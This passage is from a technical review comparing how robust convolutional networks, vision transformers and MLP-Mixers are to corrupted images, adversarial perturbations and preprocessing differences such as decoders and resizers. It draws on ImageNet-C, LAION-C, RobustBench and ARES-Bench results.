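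Several entries also look wrong. MobileViT, a small transformer with a clean accuracy of 78.4%, scores 0.57% on ImageNet-R and 0.11% on ImageNet-Sketch, about what random guessing would give. A preprocessing error is a more likely cause than a total lack of robustness. ConvNeXt's clean accuracy of 87.8% is the published figure for the largest, pretrained version. Its scores on the shifted sets, however, match those that Pinto and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt-B without extra data, which has a clean accuracy of 83.7%. Subtracting the shifted scores from 87.8% would therefore greatly overstate how much accuracy ConvNeXt loses.

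The Mixer's results are more informative because it is about as accurate on clean images as a standard ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* scores 36.1% on ImageNet-R and 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the Mixer trails it by 3.4 and 4.8 points. Benz and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-C, so the Mixer seems to be better than a ResNet-50 on corrupted photographs but worse on drawings and paintings.

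The Mixer's advantage over CNNs on corrupted images is uncertain. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby et al., 2021) evaluated 20 released networks on two of the five severity levels and found that Mixers did about as well as CNNs, while every ViT did better. It reports the same mCE, 65.54, for Mixer-B and ResNet-50, which could be a copying error. DeiT-Tiny, with five million parameters, had a better mCE of 60.08.

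### Networks that learned from pictures and captions

CLIP training teaches an image network and a text network to match pictures from the web with their captions. The image network can then classify pictures by comparing them with the class names. OpenAI released CLIP models with ResNets and with ViTs. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI trained all of them on the same data.

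In *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?* (2024), CLIP with a ResNet degrades considerably more under common corruptions than CLIP with a ViT. The ResNet version is also considerably less accurate on clean images, so its accuracy on corrupted images reflects both weaknesses. ResNet is also an old CNN design that had already fallen behind ViTs with large training sets.

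*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compares more closely matched networks. One pair, a ConvNeXt-Base and a ViT-Base/16, had CLIP training on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web pictures, and has similar ImageNet accuracy. A second pair, ConvNeXt-Base and DeiT3-Base/16, learned from labelled images. For each network, the study divides the error rate on one kind of difficult picture by the overall error rate. Within each pair, the CNN and the transformer had similar ratios. Both CLIP models had lower ratios than the supervised ones, so the type of training made more difference than the choice between a CNN and a transformer. Few CLIP-trained ConvNeXts have a ViT counterpart with the same size, accuracy and training data.

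The table shows how far each comparison controls for data and training:

| Study | Networks | Equal pretraining data? | Equal recipe? | Result on natural noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rebuilt ResNets, DeiT-S | Yes, ImageNet only | Yes, for the smaller networks | CNNs level or ahead, except on ImageNet-A |
| Pinto and colleagues | ConvNeXt, BiT, Swin, ViT | Yes, in the main tests | No | ConvNeXt and Swin close, no clear winner |
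| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ResNet, ViT | Yes, at three sizes | Not fully | ResNets ahead with little data, mostly ViTs with more |
| Paul and Chen | BiT, ViT | Yes, except for the ResNet baseline | Not fully | ViTs ahead |
| *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* | ConvNeXt, ViT | Yes, for the CLIP pair | Same type of training | About level |
| Rahman and Lee | 58 networks | No | No, for most | Best CNNs and transformers close |
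| Benz and colleagues | ResNet, ViT, Mixer | No, in the main comparison | No | ViTs ahead |

With equal data, transformers clearly beat only ResNets and BiTs. ConvNeXt matches or beats transformers wherever the pretraining data are the same.

### Can ImageNet-C still test web-trained models?

ImageNet-C tests generalisation only if its corruptions are absent from the training data, but training sets collected from the web contain most of them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the LAION collection for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions. A CLIP model may therefore score well on blur because it was trained on many blurred photographs, not because it generalises to unfamiliar corruptions.

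They built a replacement, LAION-C, with six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images onto it.
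- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each distortion has five levels. The set has 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat", and 131,040 distorted pictures in total.

To check that these are less familiar, Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between each test set and LAION. A CLIP network turns every picture into a vector, and the distance compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets of vectors:

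$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

It was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. The scores of 58 vision models also varied more on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, where they were close together. Among nine models pretrained on the same two-billion-image version of LAION, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 points on other common test sets.

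LAION-C's greater difficulty is weaker evidence that it is unfamiliar, because a distortion can also make a picture hard to classify by destroying the information in it. Li and colleagues set the highest distortion level so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance. In their tests with 19 people, however, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, so the pictures still contain enough information for a good classifier, at least below the highest levels.

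ImageNet-C can still show an engineer how well a web-trained model recognises objects in foggy or blurred photographs, and for this purpose it doesn't matter if the model learned from similar images. It no longer tests whether such a model generalises to unseen corruptions, because the training data probably includes similar ones. It is a better test of generalisation for networks trained on ImageNet alone, provided that their augmentation doesn't imitate the corruptions. It can also be used to compare a CNN and a transformer trained on the same web data, since both were trained on the same examples of blur. But if a CLIP-trained ViT beats an ImageNet-trained ResNet on ImageNet-C, the difference may be due entirely to training rather than architecture.

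## Adversarially trained CNNs and transformers

At a budget of 2/255, the ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 in RobustART classified only about 21 of 50,000 photographs correctly. Adversarially trained networks do far better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a ConvNeXt-B that classifies 66.9% of photographs correctly at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Researchers can use such networks to compare architectures at budgets where ordinarily trained networks all score about zero.

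RobustBench's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, researchers usually test with a budget of 4/255 on the 5,000 validation photographs that RobustBench selected. The score is the share of all 5,000 that a network classifies correctly under attack, so photographs it misclassifies without an attack also count as errors. At accuracies near 50%, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

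### ConvNeXt and ViT under one recipe

Singh and colleagues trained three small networks that each need about 4.5 billion operations per image: ConvNeXt-T (28.6 million parameters), ViT-S (22.1 million) and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S (22.3 million). Like a ViT, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and keeps their number constant, but it mixes them with depthwise filters instead of attention.

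They also tested each network with a convolutional stem in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. For a ViT, the stem has four convolutional layers that each halve the width of the feature map. The output is therefore $2^4 = 16$ times narrower than the image, the same size as the grid of patches. ConvNeXt normally starts with 4-pixel patches, so its stem needs only two such layers.

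All the networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. Singh and colleagues began with random weights, random crops and 50 epochs, then made three changes in turn. They switched to weights pretrained to classify clean ImageNet photographs, added heavy augmentation (mainly RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing), and extended training to 300 epochs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 after each change.

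| Network | Random start | Pretrained start | Plus heavy augmentation | Plus 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 33.5 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| ViT-S with stem | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

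Without stems, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 5.3 points before the three changes in training and by 4.6 after them. With stems, ViT-S is 2.1 points ahead after the pretrained start, so stopping there would have made the transformer look more robust, but ConvNeXt-T leads by 1.4 points after all three changes. The changes raise every network by more than 11 points, which is more than twice ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S before or after them.

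The isotropic network tests the effect of attention most clearly. Without a stem, it stays within 0.7 points of ViT-S at every stage, so replacing attention with depthwise filters makes almost no difference. With stems, the ViT ends 2.2 points ahead. ConvNeXt-T's advantage over both probably comes less from convolution itself than from its smaller patches, staged downsampling or extra parameters.

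Singh and colleagues had no pretrained weights for the networks with stems, so they started from the weights of the ordinary versions, initialized the new layers randomly, and trained the whole network on clean images for another 100 epochs. This extra training could account for part of the stem's benefit in the later columns, but not for the benefit in the first column, where the stem adds 2.6 points to the ViT, 1.8 to the isotropic network and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T.

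The rebuilt ResNets of Wang, Bai and colleagues, by contrast, did better on corrupted images with 16-pixel patches than with a stack of small filters. The best first layer may depend on the kind of noise, though the two studies also trained their networks differently.

### Attacks that the networks did not train against

A network that resists ℓ∞ attacks may still fail against others. Singh and colleagues trained their networks with changes of at most 4/255 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, then tested them with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change four colour values by their whole range. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all changes, so it allows 75 such changes, enough to turn 25 black pixels white.

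The next table gives their AutoAttack results for networks of similar size, including several that other researchers had trained.

| Network | Trained by | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **22 to 29 million parameters** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues | 67.4 | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| DeiT-S | Bai and colleagues | 66.6 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
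| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S with stem | Singh and colleagues | 72.6 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | Singh and colleagues | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| **87 to 89 million parameters** | | | | | |
| ViT-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

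The first two rows show that the tie Bai and colleagues found between DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with GELU roughly holds under ℓ∞ attacks, which both networks had trained against, but not under ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. DeiT-S is more than twice as accurate as the ResNet-50 under ℓ2 attacks and more than five times as accurate under ℓ1 attacks. Not all CNNs have this weakness, since ConvNeXt-T does about as well as ViT-S on both unfamiliar attacks.

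Among the small networks, the stem matters more than the choice between ConvNeXt and ViT. The stem adds 12.9 points to the ViT's ℓ2 accuracy and 10.4 to ConvNeXt's. With random initialization, where the extra clean training plays no part, it raises the isotropic network's accuracy from 20.8% to 40.0% and ConvNeXt-T's from 28.9% to 40.2%. Singh and colleagues do not establish why such a small change helps so much.

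The stem's effect is smaller at the base size. After 50 epochs, it adds 1.5 points to ConvNeXt-B's ℓ2 accuracy and 2.2 to ViT-B's, but lowers ViT-B's ℓ1 accuracy by 1.9. The difference between the families is larger at this size. ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks, while ViT-B leads by 7.2 under ℓ2 and 8.7 under ℓ1. These results are a good reason to choose the ViT when the type of attack can't be predicted.

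### Should ViTs train with light or heavy augmentation?

Bai and colleagues managed to train DeiT-S adversarially by phasing in strong augmentation over the first ten epochs. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, argue that leaving out strong augmentation is better. They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of patches. On 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a very small XCiT with all sixteen combinations of Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing. Its accuracy under attack was 39.2% with none of the four and 35.4% with all of them.

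They then tested their recipe on the whole of ImageNet with XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| Plus a budget that grows over the first 10 epochs | 72.0 | 29.4 |
| Plus light augmentation | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| Plus ten times the weight decay | 72.3 | 41.8 |

Light augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points. Like Bai and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues think that heavy augmentation and adversarial examples together make the images too hard to learn from. The problem also affects networks without attention. ConvNeXt-T failed completely with the usual recipe but reached 44.4% with the light one, while the same change raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%.

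Heavy augmentation raised Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points, which seems to contradict this, but they had started from pretrained weights. When they tried heavy augmentation from random weights, ConvNeXt training failed for them too. Their ViT-S gained only 0.1 points from augmentation at 50 epochs, and a further 4.8 when they extended training to 300. Because they extended training only after adding the augmentation, these results don't establish how much a lightly augmented ViT would have gained from the extra epochs alone.

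Liu and colleagues also found that augmentation helps. RandAugment and Mixup together raised their Swin-S's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 54.9%. More weight decay, however, made the network less robust, the opposite of what Debenedetti and colleagues had found. Augmentation and weight decay both limit overfitting, so the extra weight decay may be needed only when augmentation is light. The light recipe looks like the safer choice for a short run from random weights, and heavy augmentation helps when training starts from pretrained weights or runs for a long time.

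Mo and colleagues studied ViT training further, mostly on two small data sets, with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes. Their most dramatic result concerns gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient so that one bad batch can't change the weights too much. ViT-B reached 48.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with clipping, but without it training failed and the network scored 10%, which is chance level. Removing clipping lowered Swin-B's score by less than half a point.

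Mo and colleagues also found that pretraining on clean images added about 16 points on average and that SGD beat AdamW by 2.3 points for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. They call both pretraining and SGD necessary, but this doesn't hold on ImageNet, where Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT and DeiT from scratch with AdamW. Mo and colleagues also saw no benefit from doubling the number of epochs, perhaps because their data sets were much smaller than ImageNet.

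Mo and colleagues compared CNNs and transformers on the two small data sets and got opposite results. ResNet-50 beat a small Swin by 49.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10, but the Swin won by 71.8% to 61.0% on Imagenette. They suggest that low resolution may put transformers at a disadvantage. The Swin had also seen the ten Imagenette classes during its ImageNet pretraining, which would explain part of its lead if the ResNet had started from random weights.

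On full ImageNet, Mo and colleagues' Swin-B reached 38.6%, barely ahead of a WideResNet-50 with 38.1%. Singh and colleagues list two other Swin-Bs, with 48.1% and 56.2%. Training alone can therefore change a single architecture's score by more than 17 points, so a difference of a few points between a CNN and a transformer means little unless both were trained with recipes that suit them.

### Accuracy over a range of budgets

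Liu and colleagues draw the robustness curves in their benchmark, ARES-Bench, from 1,000 photographs. For each one, they use binary search to find the smallest perturbation budget at which an attack succeeds.

Among ordinarily trained networks, the accuracy ranking depends on the attack budget. Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-24 start with high clean accuracy but drop quickly as the budget grows, while a ViT with lower clean accuracy drops more slowly.

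The training budget can also make curves cross, even between networks of the same family. Liu and colleagues compared two ResNet-152s, one trained at 4/255 and the other, with added denoising layers, trained at 16/255. The first is more accurate at a test budget of 4/255 (46.7% to 41.0%), but the second is more accurate at 8/255. Among the networks trained at 4/255, the architectures rank in much the same order along the curve, so a single test budget is less misleading there.

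These are the AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255 for the networks that Liu and colleagues trained themselves:

| Family | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 54.3 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin | 55.6 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| ViT | 43.7 | 49.7 | – |

ConvNeXt and Swin have almost the same number of parameters at each of three sizes, about 48, 84 and 188 million. Swin leads at all three, but only by 13, 5 and 22 photographs out of 1,000. At the base size, the two designs are effectively tied. When Singh and colleagues tested what appear to be the same two networks on the 5,000 RobustBench photographs, Swin-B scored 56.2% and ConvNeXt-B 55.8%. Their own best ConvNeXt-B reached 56.3%.

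Both are well ahead of the plain ViT, though part of that gap comes from training. ViT-B scored 49.7% with Liu and colleagues' recipe, while Singh and colleagues' ViT-B, which has a stem and was trained for 250 epochs, reached 54.7%. The older CNNs do worst. ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, nearly ten points less than the slightly smaller ViT-S.

*EasyRobust* ranks transformers in the first five places, and its ViT-S is 4.3 points more robust than its ResNet-50. Such a ranking depends on which CNNs it includes. Judging by ARES-Bench, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt would compare far better with the transformers than a ResNet-50 does.

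### Natural shifts after adversarial training

Liu and colleagues also tested their networks without attacks on ten image sets, three that resemble the ordinary ImageNet test and seven that contain corrupted or unusual images. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training. ImageNet-C scores are 100 minus mCE, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Network | Average of ten sets | ImageNet-C | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
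|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.1 → 30.2 | 23.3 → 15.3 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 0.1 → 2.6 | 35.4 → 40.3 | 7.4 → 13.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.3 → 42.9 | 53.2 → 38.8 | 26.3 → 16.5 | 36.6 → 12.2 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 21.5 → 23.6 |
| Swin-B | 46.7 → 42.0 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 35.8 → 13.1 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 17.9 → 22.7 |
| ViT-B | 35.8 → 39.1 | 34.3 → 36.6 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 11.4 → 8.9 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 10.9 → 22.2 |

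Adversarial training improves every network on cartoons, paintings and pictures with replaced textures. It makes the ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin much worse on corrupted photographs and on objects from odd viewpoints. ConvNeXt-B declines the most on ImageNet-C, but it started out the best and ends up about level with Swin-B.

Liu and colleagues filtered out the fine detail in pictures and measured how much of it a network needs to classify them correctly. With adversarial training, the average on their scale fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50, from 28.1 to 22.5 for ConvNeXt-B, from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B and from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B. All four networks came to rely more on coarse shapes, which helps explain the pattern. Coarse shapes survive in a cartoon or a painting, but relying on them doesn't help with an unfamiliar viewpoint, which changes the shape itself.

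ViT-B is the exception, since its average rises by 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples served as data augmentation, as they may have for the poorly regularised ViTs of Tang and colleagues. The ordinary ViT-B was also weak to begin with. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, without adversarial training, averages 51.9, nearly 13 points more than the adversarially trained one. The smaller ViT-S gained only 1.2 points on average, and its ImageNet-C score fell from 32.0 to 27.8.

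These adversarially trained networks don't show the reversal in architecture ranking that RobustART reports between natural and adversarial noise. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B score higher than ViT-B on both the natural average and AutoAttack, and ViT-B scores higher than ResNet-50 on both. The loss of natural robustness comes from the training, and choosing a different one of these architectures wouldn't avoid it.

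### Larger models and more data

AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 has risen sharply since 2022, in CNNs as well as transformers. The table gives four examples on the 5,000 RobustBench photographs, not a full list of records:

| Date | Network | Family | Training images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader on RobustBench until September 2022 | WideResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | 38.1% |
| September 2022 | XCiT-L12 | Transformer | ImageNet | 47.6% |
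| 2023 | ConvNeXt-B with stem | CNN | ImageNet | 56.3% |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 1.3 billion web images and ImageNet | 71.0% |

In late 2020, every network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was a CNN, and the best, a WideResNet, had 65.9% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. ViTs had only just appeared, so their absence from the table doesn't mean they would have done worse.

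The last row of ImageNet results is a jump in scale as well as in accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a plain ViT with about a billion parameters, more than ten times as many as ConvNeXt-B has. They put its score 11.4 points above the previous record, which must therefore have been about 59.6%. Their method, AdvXL, learns from web images with captions. A text network $g$ with fixed weights turns each caption $t$ into a vector, and the image network $f_w$ learns to match it even when an attack alters the picture $x$:

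$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big)\right].$$

To reduce computation, most of the training uses small images and weak attacks, and a short final stage uses larger images and stronger attacks. In a trial with ViT-B on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues halved the image width in the first stage, which cut computation to a quarter and lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points.

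The record network trained on 5.12 billion images 84 pixels wide, equivalent to 4,000 passes through ImageNet, before moving to widths of 224 and 336. At 84 pixels, a ViT with 14-pixel patches processes only 36 patches, compared with 256 at the usual width of 224. The finished network is 83.9% accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues also report 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, although the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

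These results don't establish whether CNNs or transformers are more robust. Wang and colleagues concentrated on ViTs, so their work doesn't show whether a ConvNeXt trained with the same data and computation would do worse. Even their smaller ViT-H/14 reached 69.8%, far above any network in the earlier comparisons.

More data seems to help mainly when the network trains on attacked versions of it. Singh and colleagues gained nothing by starting from ImageNet-21k weights instead of ImageNet weights, and Mo and colleagues found the same on small data sets. Liu and colleagues found that starting from ImageNet-21k weights sped up training but barely changed Swin-B's final accuracy (57.4% against 57.3%). Starting from CLIP weights lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

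Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, half a point higher than Wang and colleagues. They credit synthetic training images and larger models. If both groups used the same attack budget and test images, the difference is within sampling error.

### Adversarially trained Mixers

The comparisons by Singh et al., Liu et al. and Debenedetti et al. at a budget of 4/255 do not include Mixers. Researchers have trained Mixers adversarially under other conditions. For example, Chen et al. used a budget of 2/255 and tested with PGD.

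The nearest substitute for a Mixer at 4/255 is PoolFormer, which Debenedetti and colleagues tested. It keeps the general layout of a transformer but replaces attention with an average over neighbouring positions. With light augmentation, PoolFormer-M12 reached 34.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.9% for DeiT-S and 44.4% for ConvNeXt-T. This score is a poor guide to how a Mixer would do, because PoolFormer's averaging is local and fixed, while a Mixer learns how to combine patches from anywhere in the image.

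## Changing the image decoder, the resizing method or the number format

RobustART ranks CNNs as the most robust to system noise, followed by transformers and then MLP-Mixers. System noise is the effect of running a network with different software from that used in training. The scores usually differ by tenths of a percentage point, and the resizing method used in training can affect them more than the architecture does.

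### How one file becomes different pixels

A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores each block as a set of coefficients, which give the strength of coarse and fine wave patterns. A decoder rebuilds the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ of a block with the inverse discrete cosine transform:

$$p_{rc} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{u=0}^{7}\sum_{v=0}^{7} s_u s_v C_{uv}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{(2r+1)u\pi}{16}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{(2c+1)v\pi}{16}\right).$$

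Here $C_{uv}$ are the stored coefficients, and the scaling factor $s_u$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for $u=0$ and 1 otherwise. All decoders start from this formula, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that some libraries use a faster version that somewhat reduces image quality. If one decoder computes 127.49 for a pixel and another computes 127.51, rounding makes them store 127 and 128.

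Resizing can change pixels much more. Suppose a row of six pixels contains a thin bright line, with the values 20, 20, 20, 220, 20, 20. Two common Python libraries, Pillow and OpenCV, shrink it to three pixels like this:

| Method | New pixels |
|---|---|
| OpenCV, nearest neighbour | 20, 20, 20 |
| Pillow, nearest neighbour | 20, 220, 20 |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 20, 120, 20 |
| Pillow, bilinear | 20, 95, 49 |

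Each new pixel lies midway between two old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one of them, and since both are equally close, the result depends on how the library breaks the tie. OpenCV takes the left pixel and loses the line, while Pillow takes the right one and keeps the line at full brightness. OpenCV's bilinear method averages the two neighbours. Pillow's bilinear method uses a wider filter when it shrinks a picture, so the middle pixel is a weighted average of four:

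$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 20 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 20 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 220 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 20 = 95.$$

Part of the line also appears in the third pixel. Bicubic interpolation, another common method, fits a smooth surface to a larger neighbourhood of pixels than bilinear interpolation does.

Changing the resizer can alter a pixel's value by more than the single step that Wang and colleagues give as the maximum for system noise. When their own artificial 6 × 6 picture is shrunk with nearest-neighbour resizing, Pillow produces an all-black image and OpenCV an all-white one. The single-step maximum may still be true of decoders.

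### ImageNet-S and the size of the effect

ImageNet-S, which is unrelated to the segmentation data set of the same name, contains ImageNet photographs decoded and resized by different libraries. The original version by Wang and colleagues covers three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resizers (the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods of Pillow and OpenCV). It stores the resulting pixel values instead of JPEG files, so a user's decoder can't introduce further changes. RobustART's version has three decoders and seven resizing modes.

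On RobustART's version, training ViT-B/16 with the full ViT recipe improves its NSD from −0.652 to −0.409, reducing the variation in its accuracy by more than a third.

For CNNs, Wang and colleagues list the accuracy of 13 pretrained networks under every decoder and resizer. The table gives five of them, including one from RegNetX, a family of efficient CNNs:

| Network | Accuracy with best resizer | Accuracy with worst resizer | Gap | Standard deviation over six resizers |
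|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 68.8% | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.0% | 76.7% | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.5% | 78.4% | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 63.8% | 61.8% | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| RegNetX-1.6G | 77.2% | 75.7% | 1.5 | 0.61 |

The gaps are more than twice as large as the standard deviations, so a score like NSD can make the worst case look milder than it is. (The averages that Wang and colleagues print for the resizers are about ten points too low, because they divided the sum of six accuracies by seven. The standard deviations are correct.)

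The choice of decoder hardly affects accuracy in this test. Each of the 13 networks has accuracies with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg that are within 0.04 percentage points of one another, or 20 photographs out of 50,000. If the same holds for the networks in RobustART, its system-noise ranking depends almost entirely on how sensitive they are to resizing.

More accurate CNNs of the same family usually vary less. RobustART's ranking used the plain recipe, which left ViT-B/16 with a clean accuracy of only 66.7%, so some of its variation may be a result of poor training. With the full recipe, its standard deviation is 0.409, lower than that of any of the 13 CNNs. The two versions of ImageNet-S use different sets of resizers, so this doesn't show that the ViT is more robust, but it makes the CNNs' lead in the ranking less certain.

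### The resizer used in training

Wang and colleagues also trained several ResNet-50s themselves, each on pictures from a different resizer, and tested them on all six:

| Resizer in training | Accuracy with the same resizer | Lowest accuracy with any resizer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | 76.6% | 72.1% | 2.02 |
| Pillow, bicubic | 76.6% | 72.8% | 1.68 |
| Pillow, nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 74.9% | 0.46 |
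| OpenCV, bilinear | 76.7% | 75.2% | 0.63 |
| OpenCV, nearest neighbour | 76.1% | 74.8% | 0.57 |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear method loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, or more than 2,200 of the 50,000 test pictures, when those pictures are resized with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. Few people would notice the change in the pictures. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods smooth a picture as they shrink it, so networks trained on their output may never learn to handle the jagged edges that nearest-neighbour shrinking leaves.

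Wang and colleagues describe a sixth network as trained with OpenCV's bicubic method, but it scores 74.8% with that method and 76.5% with Pillow's. Its results closely follow those of the network trained with Pillow's bicubic method, so it may be mislabelled.

ResNet-50's standard deviation ranges from 0.46 to 2.02 depending on the resizer used in training. By comparison, the ViT's two scores in RobustART differ by only 0.24. Training every network with the same resizer makes the comparison between families fair, but a different resizer might change their order.

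The training resizer may also explain why the pretrained ResNet-50 varies so much less than the one trained with Pillow's bilinear method. Wang and colleagues state that their pretrained networks were also trained on images prepared with Pillow's bilinear method, but all 13 score higher with OpenCV's bilinear method and higher still with DALI, NVIDIA's library for loading images quickly. This suggests that they were probably trained on images from DALI.

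### Noise before, inside and after the network

*SysNoise* (2023) is a broader benchmark that also covers differences in how hardware runs the network. The researchers trained each network with one setup, changed part of that setup at test time and recorded the drop in accuracy.

The benchmark varies the decoder, the resizing method and the colour format used to prepare images for the network. It uses four decoders, including DALI, and 11 resizing methods. The change of colour format imitates chips that decode a photograph into one brightness value and two colour values per pixel, then convert these to red, green and blue. Rounding makes the conversion inexact. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 30 and 30 has brightness and colour values of 85, 103 and 203, which convert back to 200, 29 and 30. Many chips also store only one pair of colour values for every four pixels,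 which loses more detail at coloured edges.

Inside the network, one source of noise is max-pooling, a step that shrinks a map by keeping the largest value in each window. For a map of width $W$, a window of width $K$, a border of $P$ extra pixels and steps of $S$ pixels, the output width is

$$O = \left\lfloor\frac{W-K+2P}{S}\right\rfloor + 1.$$

In a standard ResNet's max-pooling layer, $W=112$, $K=3$, $P=1$ and $S=2$, so the fraction is 55.5 and the output is 56 values wide. Some hardware rounds up instead, which gives 57 and changes what later layers receive at the edge of the map. This change alone lowers accuracy by 1.24 points for ResNet-50 and 2.40 for ResNet-18. ViT and Swin have no such layer.

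The number format is another source of noise inside the network. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). The 16-bit format FP16 keeps 10 bits of the fraction instead of 23, which leads to a rounding error of at most about 0.05% for numbers in its normal range. The 8-bit integer format INT8 is much coarser, since it can represent only 256 different values. With a step size $s$ and an offset $z$, the hardware stores a number $x$ as

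$$\bar{x} = \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(x/s) + z,\,-128,\,127\big)$$

and later recovers it as $s(\bar{x}-z)$. With a step of 0.05 and no offset, 1.23 becomes 25 steps, or 1.25. But if some numbers in the same layer are as large as 50, the step has to be about 0.4, and 1.23 becomes 1.20. A few very large numbers therefore make the rounding coarser for all the others.

Noise introduced after the network has run mainly affects object detection, where libraries differ in whether they subtract one pixel when calculating the edge of a box. For a detector built on ResNet-50, changing this step lowers mean average precision, the standard accuracy score, by 2.4 points from 37.4. Detection and segmentation networks also enlarge some of their feature maps internally, and changing the interpolation method for that step lowers the same detector's score by 1.7 points. All the changes together lower it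 by 10.7 points. The detection tests use only CNNs, so they can't be used to rank the model families.

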